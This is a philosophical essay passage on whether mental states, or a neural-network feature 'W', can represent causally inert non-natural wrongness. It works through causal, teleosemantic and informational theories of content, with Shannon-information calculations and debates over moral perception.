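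Since the first condition concerns a law, it doesn't require any X ever to have caused an "X". There could be a law connecting unicorns with "unicorn" thoughts in a world without unicorns. (In one version Fodor added that some "X"s must actually have been caused by Xs.) The argument's premise is stricter than Fodor's theory without that addition, because it requires instances of the property to have caused something. This difference doesn't help a non-naturalist, because unicorns would have effects if they existed, whereas wrong acts do exist and, if value is inert, their wrongness has no effects.

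She might reply that wrong acts do have effects. The youths' act caused the onlooker's horror, and it was a wrong act, so perhaps there is a law that wrong acts cause such reactions even though their wrongness contributes nothing. If we read the first condition this loosely, there are two laws, one connecting W with wrong acts and another connecting W with acts that fit the long natural disjunction. Since the same possible acts fall under both, breaking either law would break the other, and neither is more basic. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar problem with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't tell apart and called "jade". If one had stopped causing "jade" thoughts, the other would have stopped too, so under Fodor's second condition the thought can mean neither.

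We could try to break the tie by supposing, as Harman's defender did, that the same acts had not been wrong, even though this is impossible. If wrongness is inert, W would then still have been connected to the natural properties but not to wrongness. This makes the natural connection the basic one, so W would represent the natural disjunction. Philosophers disagree about whether we can draw conclusions from impossible suppositions, but if we can, this one counts against the non-naturalist.

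Jesse Prinz combines a lawful connection with a condition about a concept's origin. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, sets out the two parts. First, other things being equal, Xs cause tokenings of the concept in all the nearby possible worlds where the person has it. Second, an X was the concept's "incipient cause", meaning that it brought the concept into existence. The second condition excludes lookalikes that a person could have met but didn't. If water had been some other clear liquid, that liquid would have caused our "water" thoughts, but it didn't give us the concept.

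Both conditions require causes, so inert wrongness meets neither, unless we again count a wrong act as the cause even when its wrongness did nothing. But that reading lets a concept represent far too many properties. A monarch butterfly that causes someone's "monarch" concept is also an insect and an animal, and Artiga objects that Prinz's conditions already make it hard to explain why the concept isn't about butterflies in general. Explaining this is even harder if we ignore which of the butterfly's properties did the causing.

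Prinz's second condition is also hard to apply to a network. Artiga imagines someone whose first "crocodile" thought was a response to a caiman, but who has applied the concept to crocodiles ever since. It is implausible either that he has been wrong all his life or that he acquired a new concept at some precise moment. Features usually take shape gradually during training, so there may be no first moment at which W existed, and no reason to give a special role to the text at any particular point.

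### What a state is for

Teleosemantic theories explain a state's content by the function of the state, or of the system that makes or uses it. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading defenders of this approach, base these functions mainly on natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a diseased heart has that function even if it can't perform it. A state can likewise have the function of representing something and fail to do so.

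*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates the idea with neurons that dragonflies use in hunting. If we pretend that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, selection seems to have favoured these neurons for firing when a mosquito is nearby, so their firing represents a mosquito. But the neurons respond to anything small and dark that moves in the right way, and dragonflies benefit from catching mosquitoes because mosquitoes are nutritious. So the neurons might represent a small, dark, moving thing, or food, or a mosquito.

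Neander's theory requires the represented property to be a cause, but Millikan's doesn't, which matters if value is causally inert. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents what the system producing it has the function of responding to. Responding to something means being affected by it, so the property must cause the state, at least when the system works as it should. Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the state. For her, the content is the condition that must hold for the user to succeed in the way its ancestors did. The dragonfly needs food to be where it snaps, whatever made its neurons fire. This condition has to help explain past success, but it doesn't have to cause the state.

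Werner thinks that teleosemantics could, in principle, allow concepts to represent causally inert properties. For example, he says, natural selection could favour creatures that grasp addition and division because these concepts help them to reason in useful ways, even though addition has no effects. But he argues that this does not help non-naturalists, because of the function of moral concepts. He considers Neil Sinclair's proposal that moral concepts evolved to coordinate people's behaviour, by solving problems in which everyone does better if people cooperate. If that is their function, Werner says, they encourage behaviour that increases fitness, and increasing fitness is a natural property. He adds that even if non-natural wrongness always accompanied the property that moral concepts evolved to track, the concepts would still refer to the natural property.

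Werner's conclusion is probably right, but he moves too quickly from what a concept does to what it represents. A rabbit's "dog" state helps the rabbit survive by making it freeze, yet the state represents a dog, not survival or freezing. If serving a natural purpose were enough to give a concept natural content, the same argument would apply to addition, since survival is as natural a result of good arithmetic as of good behaviour. Werner would then have to withdraw his concession about mathematics.

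A better version of the argument starts from the conditions under which moral thoughts succeed in coordinating people. Suppose two farmers both think it wrong to take more than a fair share of water from a stream. These thoughts coordinate them if each expects the other to take only a fair share and to resent her if she takes more, and if the stream can supply both shares. These conditions are all natural, and they seem to explain the success without a further, non-natural wrongness. Such a thought may also work more like an instruction than a report, in which case there may be no condition for it to represent. Either way, the non-naturalist needs moral thoughts to have a function whose success depends on non-natural value itself. Werner reports that no non-naturalist has tried to base an account of moral content on teleosemantics.

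### "If" and "only if"

None of this establishes the first premise of the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all offered sufficient conditions for content. They claimed that a state represents X if it has the right connection with X, not that it represents X only if it has that connection. Being a spaniel is sufficient for being a dog, but a terrier is also a dog. So even if wrongness can't satisfy Stampe's condition or Fodor's, their theories leave open whether W represents it. Martinez's review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* describes teleosemantics, too, as a search for sufficient conditions.

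Critics often state these theories more strongly than their proponents do. Werner's simple causal theory uses "if and only if", as does Ludwig's summary of Dretske. The encyclopedia entry says that an argument by Todd Buras also overstates the theories. Buras observed that a thought such as "This thought is realised in brain tissue" is about itself, although nothing causes itself. If there are such thoughts, they refute the claim that every state represents one of its causes, but Stampe, Dretske and Fodor never made that claim.

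The stronger premise needs an argument, and Fodor supplies part of one. He wrote in 1984 that there had only ever been two sorts of naturalistic theory of representation, one based on resemblance and the other on causation, and that resemblance certainly fails. A thought of one particular tiger isn't about a second tiger, however alike the two may be. If representation must rest on some natural relation, and causation is the only candidate left, then a state can't represent a property that causes nothing.

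This argument depends on its list of candidates. Dretske's information and Millikan's functions are also naturalistic relations, and neither requires the represented property to cause the state. Fodor assumed at the start of his paper that the things under discussion were of kinds that can be causes, so his survey didn't cover inert properties. A more cautious argument would be that nobody has identified a sufficient condition for representation that a state and non-natural wrongness jointly meet. The original argument concludes that no state could represent wrongness, but this one gives only a reason to doubt that W does.

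### Numbers, unicorns and crumpled shirts

The best-known reason to reject the stronger premise is that people think about addition and negation, and neither seems to cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, causal theorists usually respond that their conditions are only sufficient, and that thoughts about abstract objects get their content in another way. One suggestion is that this content comes from how a symbol interacts with other symbols. For example, a symbol might mean "and" because anyone who accepts two claims joined by it will accept each separately, and vice versa.

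Moore put goodness in the same class as numbers, so a non-naturalist may want the same exemption from the causal requirement for wrongness. If causal theorists make an exception for addition, they can't fairly reject hers merely because wrongness is inert. But the exemption alone wouldn't explain how "wrong" could represent wrongness. In the case of "and", the pattern of inference plausibly replaces causation, because it seems to leave little doubt about what the symbol means. She would need to find something that determines the meaning of "wrong" as clearly.

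The comparison is also imperfect in a way that favours her. Dretske's definition of information excludes arithmetic for a non-causal reason. The probability that seven and five make twelve is 1 whether or not any signal arrives, so no signal can carry that information. But someone who knows only that the youths have done something to a cat can't be certain that it was wrong, so the wrongness of a particular act is at least the sort of thing a signal could be informative about.

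Causal theorists can also deal with things that cause nothing by building complex contents out of simpler ones. No unicorns exist to cause thoughts of unicorns, but a thought of a unicorn may combine representations of a horse, a horn and the relation of having one, each of which can have an ordinary causal history. "Murder" might similarly combine "killing" with "wrong", though causal theorists would still have to explain "wrong".

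Moore's claim that good is simple doesn't quite close off this route, because a complex representation can pick out a simple property, as "the colour of ripe lemons" picks out yellow. Perhaps a thought could pick out wrongness as "the non-natural property that all these acts share", using only logical terms and representations of the acts. But it is difficult to make the description fit exactly one property, since the acts might share several non-natural properties, or none. Narrowing it down by adding "the one that makes them deserve blame" introduces another evaluative term.

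In a 1986 paper on why paramecia don't have mental representations, Fodor suggested another way a mind might respond to properties it doesn't detect directly. A paramecium that swims away from light is responding to a property that figures in laws of nature. People can also respond to a shirt's being crumpled, although there are no laws about crumpled shirts as such. Fodor thought that we detect and represent properties that do figure in laws, such as shape and shading, and infer from them that the shirt is crumpled. He thought the ability to respond selectively to properties that don't figure in laws distinguishes creatures that have mental representations from those that don't.

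If value is inert, wrongness presumably doesn't figure in any causal law, so it is natural to treat it in the same way. The onlooker would detect the flames and the animal's cries, and infer that the act is wrong. But a crumpled shirt is not inert, since it looks different from a smooth one and takes longer to iron. "Crumpled shirt" may also be a complex representation whose parts have causes in the usual way. And inference explains only how a person arrives at a thought, not what the thought is about. Two people could see the same flames, hear the same cries and reason in exactly the same way to the conclusion "That's wrong", even if one person's thought is about a non-natural property and the other's is about suffering for no benefit.

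## Can a state carry information about a property that causes nothing?

Dretske's definition of information requires a signal to make something certain but doesn't require that thing to cause the signal, so W could carry information about wrongness even if wrongness is inert. The certainty requirement is fairly easy to meet, but it is much harder to find a sense in which W carries information about wrongness rather than about the natural properties that make acts wrong.

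### How information and causation differ

Dretske argued in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) that information and causation are different relations. When two televisions in different cities show the same live broadcast, anyone who sees one screen can tell what is on the other. Neither television affects the other, but each carries information about the other because the station causes both pictures. Dretske called a connection of this sort a ghost channel.

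In another of his examples, there is a peanut under one of four shells. A player who has already found the first two shells empty turns over the third, which is empty too. She now has the information that the peanut is under the fourth shell, though the peanut has had no effect on the third. A newcomer who sees only the third shell turned over doesn't get this information, because the information someone gets from a signal depends on what she already knows.

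Causation can also occur without information. In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske adapts an example from the 1981 book. Eight employees draw lots to decide who will do an unpleasant job, then send their employer a memo naming that person. Barbara's health is delicate, so they agree to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. If the lot falls on Herman, that causes his name to appear on the memo, but the memo doesn't carry the information that he drew the lot, because his name would also have appeared if Barbara had drawn it.

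W can carry information about an inert property because of what Dretske calls the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still has the original text. Suppose W's activity makes it certain that an act had all the base properties of the cat's burning. Any act with those properties is wrong, so W's activity also makes it certain that the act was wrong, even if its wrongness caused nothing.

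Dretske counts only lawful connections, but the connection between an act's base properties and its wrongness is not accidental. Non-naturalists think it holds in every possible situation, which is more than most philosophers claim for the laws of physics. A critic could insist that only causal laws count, but Dretske required laws because they support claims about what would have happened otherwise, and necessary connections also support such claims. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, also interprets the requirement broadly, so that a signal carrying the information that something is F also carries the information about whatever being F entails "nomically, logically, or analytically".

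Dretske even allows information to be a cause, in a limited sense. Suppose a friend has arranged to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. The pattern of knocks carries the information that your friend has arrived, and if the pattern makes you believe this, Dretske counts the information as a cause of your belief. The noise might also scare away a fly, but any loud knocking would have done that, so the information didn't scare the fly. By this standard, the information that an act is wrong can cause W's activity if W responds to the wording that carries it, even though the wrongness itself causes nothing. But the same wording also carries information about the act's base properties, so we need a way to compare the two.

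### Measuring information

Dretske's definition is all or nothing, because it requires the signal to make something certain. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought this was a mistake, though not a fatal one. Dretske's reply to such objections is that anything less than certainty would violate the xerox principle, since small chances of error at each step can add up to a large one. His definition also can't be used to compare how much W reveals about different properties. For that we need the measure Claude Shannon developed in 1948 for communication engineering.

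Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. When the lot picks one of eight equally likely employees, this generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three halvings reduce eight possibilities to one. If the memo always gives the right name, it carries all 3 bits. Under the plan to protect Barbara, a memo naming Herman leaves two people equally likely to have been picked, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Such a memo arrives a quarter of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty, which engineers call equivocation, is 0.25 bits. The memo carries 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits on average.

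The general formula for the information that a state S carries about X is:

I(S;X) = H(X) − H(X|S)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X before we know S, and H(X|S) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know S. When the possibilities aren't equally likely, we calculate the uncertainty by multiplying each possibility's probability p by −log₂ p and adding the results.

I(S;X) is called mutual information because it is the same in both directions, so the memo carries as much information about the lot as the lot does about the memo. Ay (2020), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, points out that this looks puzzling if we take mutual information to measure causal influence, since the lot affects the memo and not the reverse. The explanation is that Ay's reversed probabilities follow from the ordinary rules of probability, whatever the mechanism is.

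### Why a state can't carry more information about value than about its base

Let N be an act's base properties and V its value. Because V supervenes on N, V is a function of N, just as whether a number is even is a function of the number. Anyone who knew N, and knew which values go with which base properties, could work out V without further evidence.

We can divide up the information that S carries about N and V together by starting with either one:

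I(S;N,V) = I(S;N) + I(S;V|N)

I(S;N,V) = I(S;V) + I(S;N|V)

The term I(S;V|N) is the information that S adds about the act's value when we already know its base properties. Since the base properties settle the value, S has nothing to add, and this term is zero. The right-hand sides are equal, so:

I(S;N) = I(S;V) + I(S;N|V)

Mutual information is never negative, so it follows that:

I(S;V) ≤ I(S;N)

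This is a special case of the data processing inequality. W can carry information about value, but never more than about the base. The difference is I(S;N|V), the information W carries about an act's base properties beyond its value.

In Dretske's barometer example, low pressure makes a storm likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a barometer with an added humidity sensor might carry more information about the storm than about the pressure. By contrast, no instrument could carry more information about an act's value than about its complete base, because the base settles the value.

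The theorem applies only if N includes the whole base. Suppose a researcher records whether each act is violent and finds that W carries more information about wrongness than about violence. This doesn't show that W detects something non-natural, because W could be responding to deceit or broken promises, which she didn't record.

### An example with eight kinds of act

Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of act, each specific enough to settle every base property, and only the first four are wrong. Before we look at W, we have 3 bits of uncertainty about the kind of act and 1 bit about whether it is wrong.

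Suppose first that W is active for exactly the first four kinds. Knowing whether W is active then settles whether the act is wrong, so W carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about wrongness. Knowing this also narrows the eight possible kinds to four, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty, so W carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the base.

W carries much less information about whether the act is of the first kind. That has a probability of 1/8, so our uncertainty about it beforehand is:

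−(1/8) log₂ (1/8) − (7/8) log₂ (7/8) ≈ 0.544 bits

When W is inactive, the act is definitely not of the first kind. When W is active, which happens half the time, the probability that the act is of the first kind is 1/4 and the uncertainty is about 0.811 bits. The average uncertainty is 0.406 bits, so W carries 0.544 − 0.406 ≈ 0.14 bits about whether the act is of the first kind. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table.

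| Property of the act | Information W carries about it |
|---|---|
| Being of kind 1 | 0.14 bits |
| Being of kind 1 or 2 | 0.31 bits |
| Being of kind 1, 2 or 3 | 0.55 bits |
| Being of kind 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1 bit |
| Being of kind 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0.55 bits |
| Being wrong | 1 bit |

W carries much more information about wrongness than about any one kind of act. A non-naturalist might conclude that W is about wrongness, for the same reason that redness was a better cause of the pigeon's peck than scarlet. But W carries exactly as much information about the natural property of being an act of one of the first four kinds as it does about wrongness.

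Now suppose W makes mistakes, so that it is active for kinds 1, 2, 3 and 5. It still narrows eight kinds to four, so it carries 1 bit about the base. But the probability that the act is wrong is now 3/4 when W is active and 1/4 when it is inactive. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.811 bits either way, so W carries only 1 − 0.811 ≈ 0.19 bits about wrongness. It carries a full bit about the natural property of being of kind 1, 2, 3 or 5.

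In this example, then, W can carry as much information about wrongness as about the natural property it is most informative about, but no more. Whichever kinds of act W responds to, being of one of those kinds is itself a natural property. W's activity settles whether an act has that property, and W can't be more informative than that about any property.

These figures are averages, which can hide how much information a particular signal carries. If W were active only for kinds 1 and 2, it would carry just 0.31 bits about wrongness, because its inactivity would leave a good deal of doubt. But whenever W was active, the act would certainly be wrong, so on Dretske's definition its activity would carry that information. Similarly, the employer can rely on a memo with Nancy's name on it, although the average for all memos is only 2.75 bits. Dretske held in 1981 that the individual signal is what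 matters. But considering individual signals doesn't separate wrongness from its natural counterpart, because any signal that makes it certain that the act is wrong also makes it certain that the act is of one of the first four kinds.

The tie doesn't depend on how we list the kinds of act, although the amounts of information do. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* objects to Dretske's use of Shannon's measure because amounts of information are well defined only if the range of possibilities is. If we added eight permissible kinds of act that W doesn't respond to, with all sixteen equally likely, the information that W carries about wrongness in the first case would fall from 1 bit to 0.81, and so would the information it carries about whether an act is of one of the first four kinds.

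### Jackson's argument

Frank Jackson's argument extends this result from eight invented kinds of act to every evaluative property. Supervenience guarantees that each evaluative property is necessarily coextensive with a disjunction of non-evaluative descriptions, so each has an equivalent descriptive property. The disjunction may be infinitely long, so nobody could write it down, but the argument requires only that the descriptive property exists.

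Jackson concludes that the evaluative property and its descriptive equivalent are identical. He finds it hard to see why we would care about a second property. If we know that an act will kill many people and save nobody, we already have enough reason not to do it, and don't need to check whether it has some further property that only moral words can pick out.

Non-naturalists reply that two properties can be distinct even if they necessarily belong to the same things. In every possible situation, the number 2 is both the only even prime number and the next whole number after 1, yet the first property seems to concern divisibility and the second counting. To explain why we should care about wrongness, a non-naturalist can say that an act's being wrong partly consists in the deaths being a decisive reason against it, so wrongness is not an additional reason alongside the deaths.

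Information can't settle the dispute between Jackson and the non-naturalist over wrongness. If two properties belong to the same things in every possible situation, they are equally probable before a signal arrives and equally probable afterwards. Any measure based on these probabilities, including Dretske's, Shannon's and one with a lower threshold of the kind Suppes might accept, will therefore treat them alike. If Jackson is right, W carries information about wrongness, which is a descriptive property. If the non-naturalist is right, W carries information about both a descriptive property and a non-natural one, and the probabilities don't favour the non-natural one.

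This assumes that the probabilities are objective. Dretske mentions that we could instead treat them as someone's degrees of confidence, though he prefers not to. Doing so breaks the tie. Suppose an observer is 80% confident that the wrong kinds of act are kinds 1 to 4, and 20% confident that they are kinds 1, 2, 3 and 5. If W is active for exactly the first four kinds, she is 95% confident that an act is wrong when W is active and 5% confident when it is inactive. For her, W carries about 0.71 bits of information about whether an act is wrong, but still carries 1 bit about whether it belongs to one of the first four kinds. Subjective probabilities therefore favor the natural property here, because the observer's moral uncertainty reduces only the information W carries about wrongness.

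### Can anything break the tie?

Dretske knew that a signal's content can't be all the information it carries. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. In his 1981 book, he proposed that a state's content is the most specific information it carries. He compared a photograph of a cup of coffee with the sentence "The cup has coffee in it". The photograph also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like, but the most specific information the sentence gives about the cup is that it has coffee in it.

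This rule separates squares from rectangles, but it never favours wrongness over every natural property. If W is active only for kinds 1 and 2, the information that the act is of one of those kinds is more specific than the information that it is wrong. If W is active for all four wrong kinds and no others, being wrong and being of one of those four kinds are equally specific, because each follows from the other. And if W is ever active for a permissible act, its activity doesn't carry the information that an act is wrong.

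Dretske had another test, which *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* explains with his example of a doorbell. The sound of the bell carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button, yet we hear the bell and not the button. According to Dretske, this is because the sound carries information about the button only through the link between the button and the bell. If a short circuit makes the bell ring at random, our experience still carries information about the bell but no longer about the button. He concluded that the experience represents the bell primarily and the button only secondarily.

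To apply this test to W, we would have to suppose that acts of the first four kinds were no longer wrong. This is the same impossible supposition that counted against the non-naturalist on Fodor's theory. It counts against her here too, because W would still carry information about the kinds of act but not about wrongness, so wrongness is in the same position as the button.

The doorbell raises a further problem. By the same test, we seem to hear our eardrums, since our experience carries information about the bell only because of the link between the bell and the eardrum. Dretske's reply, which appeals to perceptual constancy, may look more promising for the non-naturalist. A plate looks round from many angles, although it projects a different pattern onto the retina each time, so the experience carries information about the plate's shape and not about any particular pattern. Similarly,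 W is active for cruelty, theft and betrayal, which differ in most other ways, and a non-naturalist could say that it represents the wrongness they share.

Dan Ryder, commenting on that post about eardrums, raised an objection that applies to both cases. The experience may not be linked to any one retinal pattern, but it is linked at least as reliably to the disjunction of all the patterns that produce it. Dretske had a reply based on learning. When people learn new ways to recognise something, the list of patterns changes while the thing stays the same, so the thing is a better candidate for what the state represents throughout. W might likewise begin to respond to insider trading late in its training, and the non-naturalist could say that it had been about wrongness from the start. Ryder answered that the longest disjunction, which includes the patterns people have yet to learn, doesn't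 change either. Jackson's disjunction is of this kind, since it includes every possible way of being wrong.

Fodor's asymmetric dependence does help with specific kinds of act. Suppose the network's developers retrain W to ignore kind 1, and it still responds to kinds 2, 3 and 4. Those responses then don't depend on its response to kind 1, so we have no reason to say that W represents kind 1 and responds to the others by mistake. But no retraining could separate wrongness from the disjunction, because the same possible acts fall under both.

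The non-naturalist can fairly point out that she isn't the only one with this problem. In the discussion after Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan noted that any informational relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached cow parts, since neither can be present without the other. People nonetheless think about cows rather than undetached cow parts. An informational theory therefore needs to add something to explain this, and perhaps the addition would also select wrongness over its natural counterpart.

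That depends on what the addition is. In the same discussion, Ryder suggested that natural selection favoured a visual system that tracks whole objects, because the most natural causal explanation of the system's success mentions objects and not their undetached parts. If wrongness is inert, it has no place in a causal explanation, so this solution would favour the natural property. Daniel Weiskopf was more pessimistic, and thought progress would require very strong, arguably non-naturalistic, assumptions about which properties a state can represent. A non-naturalist may be happy to make such assumptions, but then the assumptions, rather than information, would explain why a thought is about wrongness.

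### Moral principles

The examples so far concern information about particular acts, but many moral thoughts are general, such as the thought that needless cruelty is wrong. Philosophers usually hold that basic moral principles are necessary if true. In that case, on Dretske's definition, no signal carries the information that needless cruelty is wrong, just as none carries the information that seven and five make twelve. Similarly, on Shannon's measure, every state carries 0 bits about the principle because there is no uncertainty to remove.

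Adams reports that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap held that logical and mathematical truths generate no information, and that philosophers still argue about this. Dretske points out that if knowing a fact takes only as much information as the fact generates, then, oddly, any signal is enough for knowing a necessary truth. We could know that 3 is the cube root of 27 on the word of an unreliable man named Bubba. By the same reasoning, a person could learn that needless cruelty is wrong by tossing a coin to choose between that principle and its opposite.

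In 1981 Dretske avoided this result by applying his theory of knowledge only to facts that could have been otherwise. That would leave out moral principles. As an alternative, he describes measuring how reliable a speaker is across everything he might say. We could assess a moral adviser this way by asking how many of the principles she might endorse are true. This would distinguish a good adviser from a coin toss, but it wouldn't show that her principles are about non-natural wrongness, because exactly the same principles would be true if her word "wrong" stood for the natural disjunction.

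However, an informational theorist doesn't need a separate signal for every principle. The thought that needless cruelty is wrong could get its content from its component concepts, such as cruelty and wrongness, which people also use to think about particular acts, where signals can be informative. But this explains how the thought could be about non-natural wrongness only if something has already made the concept of wrongness stand for that property and not for the disjunction.

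## Can a causally inert property be perceived?

The onlooker who finds the youths burning the cat may say afterwards that she saw it was wrong. If that is literally true, her visual experience represented wrongness. Experiences are states, so if wrongness is inert, hers is a counterexample to the argument's first premise, that a state represents a property only if instances of that property cause the state. Quite a few philosophers now defend moral perception, and some of them think non-naturalists can accept it too. Most defenders want to explain how we have moral knowledge, so it takes some work to find out what their arguments imply about content.

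### The causal objection

It is controversial whether we perceive acts as wrong, but nobody doubts that we see acts that are wrong. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, points out that even a dog can see such acts, and presumably the dog doesn't see their wrongness. Crow (2014), in *The Mystery of Moral Perception*, quotes a passage in which Justin McBrayer draws a related distinction. The first time McBrayer saw the president of his university, he didn't perceive him as the president.

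The causal objection to moral perception has two premises, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*. To perceive a property, a person must stand in the appropriate causal relation to it, and nobody ever stands in that relation to a moral property. So it seems that nobody perceives wrongness.

McBrayer replied in 2010 that the objection fails whatever moral properties turn out to be. He first considered the view that they are secondary properties, which a thing has if people perceive it as having them in suitable conditions. Colours are the usual example. On this view, we see that a chair is brown even though other properties of the chair, not its brownness, cause us to see brown. Similarly, the ordinary properties of a father's hug could make the hug good and also cause us to perceive its goodness. This reply won't help a follower of Moore. If being brown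 is partly a matter of looking brown to us, that explains why our experiences of brown are about brownness, but Moore didn't think that goodness depended on how anything looks to us.

If moral properties are instead identical with natural ones, then we perceive them the same way we perceive chairs, cars and human actions. This reply rejects the argument's second premise, so a non-naturalist can't use it.

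For non-natural properties, McBrayer replies that the objector really wants a non-accidental connection between our perceptual beliefs and the moral facts. Crow reports that McBrayer would amend the causal requirement to allow any relation that ensures this. Supervenience seems to be such a relation, since the onlooker is in causal contact with base properties that guarantee the wrongness of the burning.

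But a non-accidental connection isn't enough for perception. A child who looks at a triangle on a flat sheet of paper is in causal contact with properties that guarantee that its angles add up to 180 degrees. No connection could be less accidental, yet she doesn't perceive the triangle as having that angle sum. Her experience would have to be different to represent that fact.

McBrayer can accept this because he treats the two questions separately. In his doctoral thesis, *A defense of moral perception*, he says that perception must satisfy both an external and an internal constraint. The external constraint concerns the perceiver's causal relation to the moral fact, and the internal one requires her to have a mental state that represents a moral property. His reply to the causal objection deals only with the external constraint, but a theory of content has to explain only how the internal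 one is met.

### Perceiving injustice through its grounds

Audi tries to say more about what the experience is like. He begins by observing that we perceive most things by perceiving other things. We see a tree by seeing its shape and the colour of its leaves, and similarly we can see one person wrong another by seeing him slash her tyres. Audi calls colours, shapes and movements "perceptual" properties. Wrongness isn't one of them, but he thinks it is perceptible, because we can perceive it by perceiving the properties that ground it.

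Audi thinks we can perceive injustice even though experience doesn't picture it. Suppose an observer watches aid workers lay out boxes of food for needy families. Her experience maps the size and position of each box, but not the justice of the distribution. If she sees the smallest family receive the largest box, she may have a felt sense that the distribution doesn't fit the families' needs. Audi thinks this feeling blends with her view of the boxes into one experience, which is a perception of injustice.

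To explain how such a perception can be causal, Audi describes recognising a woman called Rosaria in an airport. Her colour and shape are the main causes of his recognising her, and the property of being Rosaria isn't a cause. In moral perception, the base properties are the main causes, and Audi stays neutral on whether moral properties are causes too. He also compares seeing injustice with seeing anger. We see that a man is angry by seeing effects of his anger, such as a red face and shouting, whereas we see a wrong by seeing its grounds. Audi doesn't think this difference matters, since we can know a thing by "causes that guarantee it" as well as by its effects.

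However, the visible grounds of a wrong rarely guarantee that the act is wrong. A man slashing a car's tyres may own the car, and Audi accepts that the observer needs to know whose it is. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, adds that the grounds of a moral property often include complicated social and historical facts that nobody can see. Audi can allow for this, because he requires only that the connection between the visible grounds and the wrong not be accidental. That is reasonable for an account of knowledge, since we know many things on evidence that doesn't guarantee them.

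The example of Rosaria is less helpful as a model of content. Suppose Rosaria's identical twin walks through the airport instead. Audi would have the same experience and mistakenly think "There's Rosaria". His thought is about Rosaria and not her sister because Rosaria is the one he has met, just as the photograph is of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. So even though being Rosaria doesn't cause the recognition, Rosaria herself helped to give it its content. The onlooker has met plenty of wrong acts, but if wrongness is inert, she has had no contact with wrongness itself that could help to give her thought its content in the same way.

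Jonathan Dancy raised a related difficulty. He argued that adding the feeling of outrage to the sight of a stabbing doesn't seem to produce a state with moral content. Audi replies that the feeling is integrated with the perception and not merely added to it. He also says that, in one sense, an experience represents wrongdoing simply by representing the properties that ground it, because their presence entails the wrongdoing. This sense is too broad to be of much use, since it also covers the dog that sees the tyres being slashed and the child who sees everything that fixes the sum of the triangle's angles. The felt sense of unfittingness therefore has to distinguish moral perception from these cases, and Audi would need to explain why that feeling is about injustice and not just about a large box going to a small family.

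### Moral knowledge without moral experience

Sarah McGrath avoids this difficulty by not requiring experience to have moral content. In *Moral knowledge by perception* (2004), she argues that if we have any moral knowledge, we get some of it in the way we get knowledge of our immediate surroundings. She later argues, in *Moral perception and its rivals*, that the other explanations of this knowledge become less plausible the more closely we examine them.

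McGrath's main example, as Wodak (2019) presents it in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, takes place in a grocery store's parking lot. You see a frustrated adult hit a child across the face, and the child pulls back in pain. According to some austere theories, vision represents little beyond colours and shapes, so your experience doesn't represent the adult, the frustration or the pain. Even someone who holds such a theory should agree that you know by sight that the adult hit the child. McGrath says you also know by sight that the adult acted wrongly. What you see prompts you to believe it immediately, without inference.

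She defends this by arguing that you did not infer it. To infer that the adult acted wrongly, you would need to know a sufficient condition for acting wrongly, and know it as well as you know that this act was wrong. You would also have to base your belief on that condition. Few witnesses could state such a condition, and most would be surprised that they had relied on one.

Wodak replies that we often seem to apply rules we can't state. Any fluent speaker can tell that "this sentence are ungrammatical" is ungrammatical, but many would struggle to state the rule for subject-verb agreement accurately. The witness may also rely on a rule that has exceptions, such as that hitting children is wrong, much as we infer that Tweety can fly from the fact that Tweety is a bird. And McGrath considers only perception and inference, whereas the belief might come from intuition. Intuition would also explain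 what we know about imaginary cases, which nobody perceives.

Whoever is right about knowledge, McGrath's position doesn't answer the question about content. On her view, wrongness is represented by the belief that the experience prompts rather than by the experience itself, but we still need to explain how the belief gets its content. What prompts a thought doesn't by itself explain what the thought is about. A blow to the head, for example, can prompt a thought about a dog.

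According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGrath also thinks that experience trains our perceptual systems to detect things that matter morally, such as the whimper of a kicked dog. Such training could make our responses, or feature W's, more reliable, but it wouldn't settle what they represent.

### Werner's two causal conditions

Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, defends the stronger view that experience itself can represent moral properties. He considers three claims that look inconsistent:

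1. Non-natural moral properties cause nothing.
2. We have access to non-natural moral properties through perception.
3. Perception is essentially causal.

Werner thinks that all three could be true. Suppose Norma sees that it is bad that Tibbles the cat is on fire. Light from Tibbles reaches her eyes, so her perception is causal, even if the badness contributes nothing to it. The three claims conflict only if we read the third as what Werner calls the strict causal condition. On this condition, if a property F is part of the content of someone's perceptual experience, then F, or the fact that something is F, must at least partly cause that experience. This is almost exactly the first premise of the argument against representing value, limited to perceptual experiences.

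Werner rejects the strict condition because it would rule out too much. He is addressing people who already think that experience can represent "high-level" properties, such as being a table, as well as colours and shapes. Many of them think we also perceive absences, such as a gap in a row of coins, the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, or silence. It isn't clear that the lack of something can cause anything. Others think we perceive what the psychologist James Gibson called affordances, which are the possibilities for action that our surroundings offer us, as when a cup looks like something we could pick up. The cup's structure makes this possible and also affects our eyes, but the possibility itself doesn't seem to be a further cause. Finally, some philosophers think we can literally see someone's anger, and their view doesn't usually depend on whether mental states are really causes.

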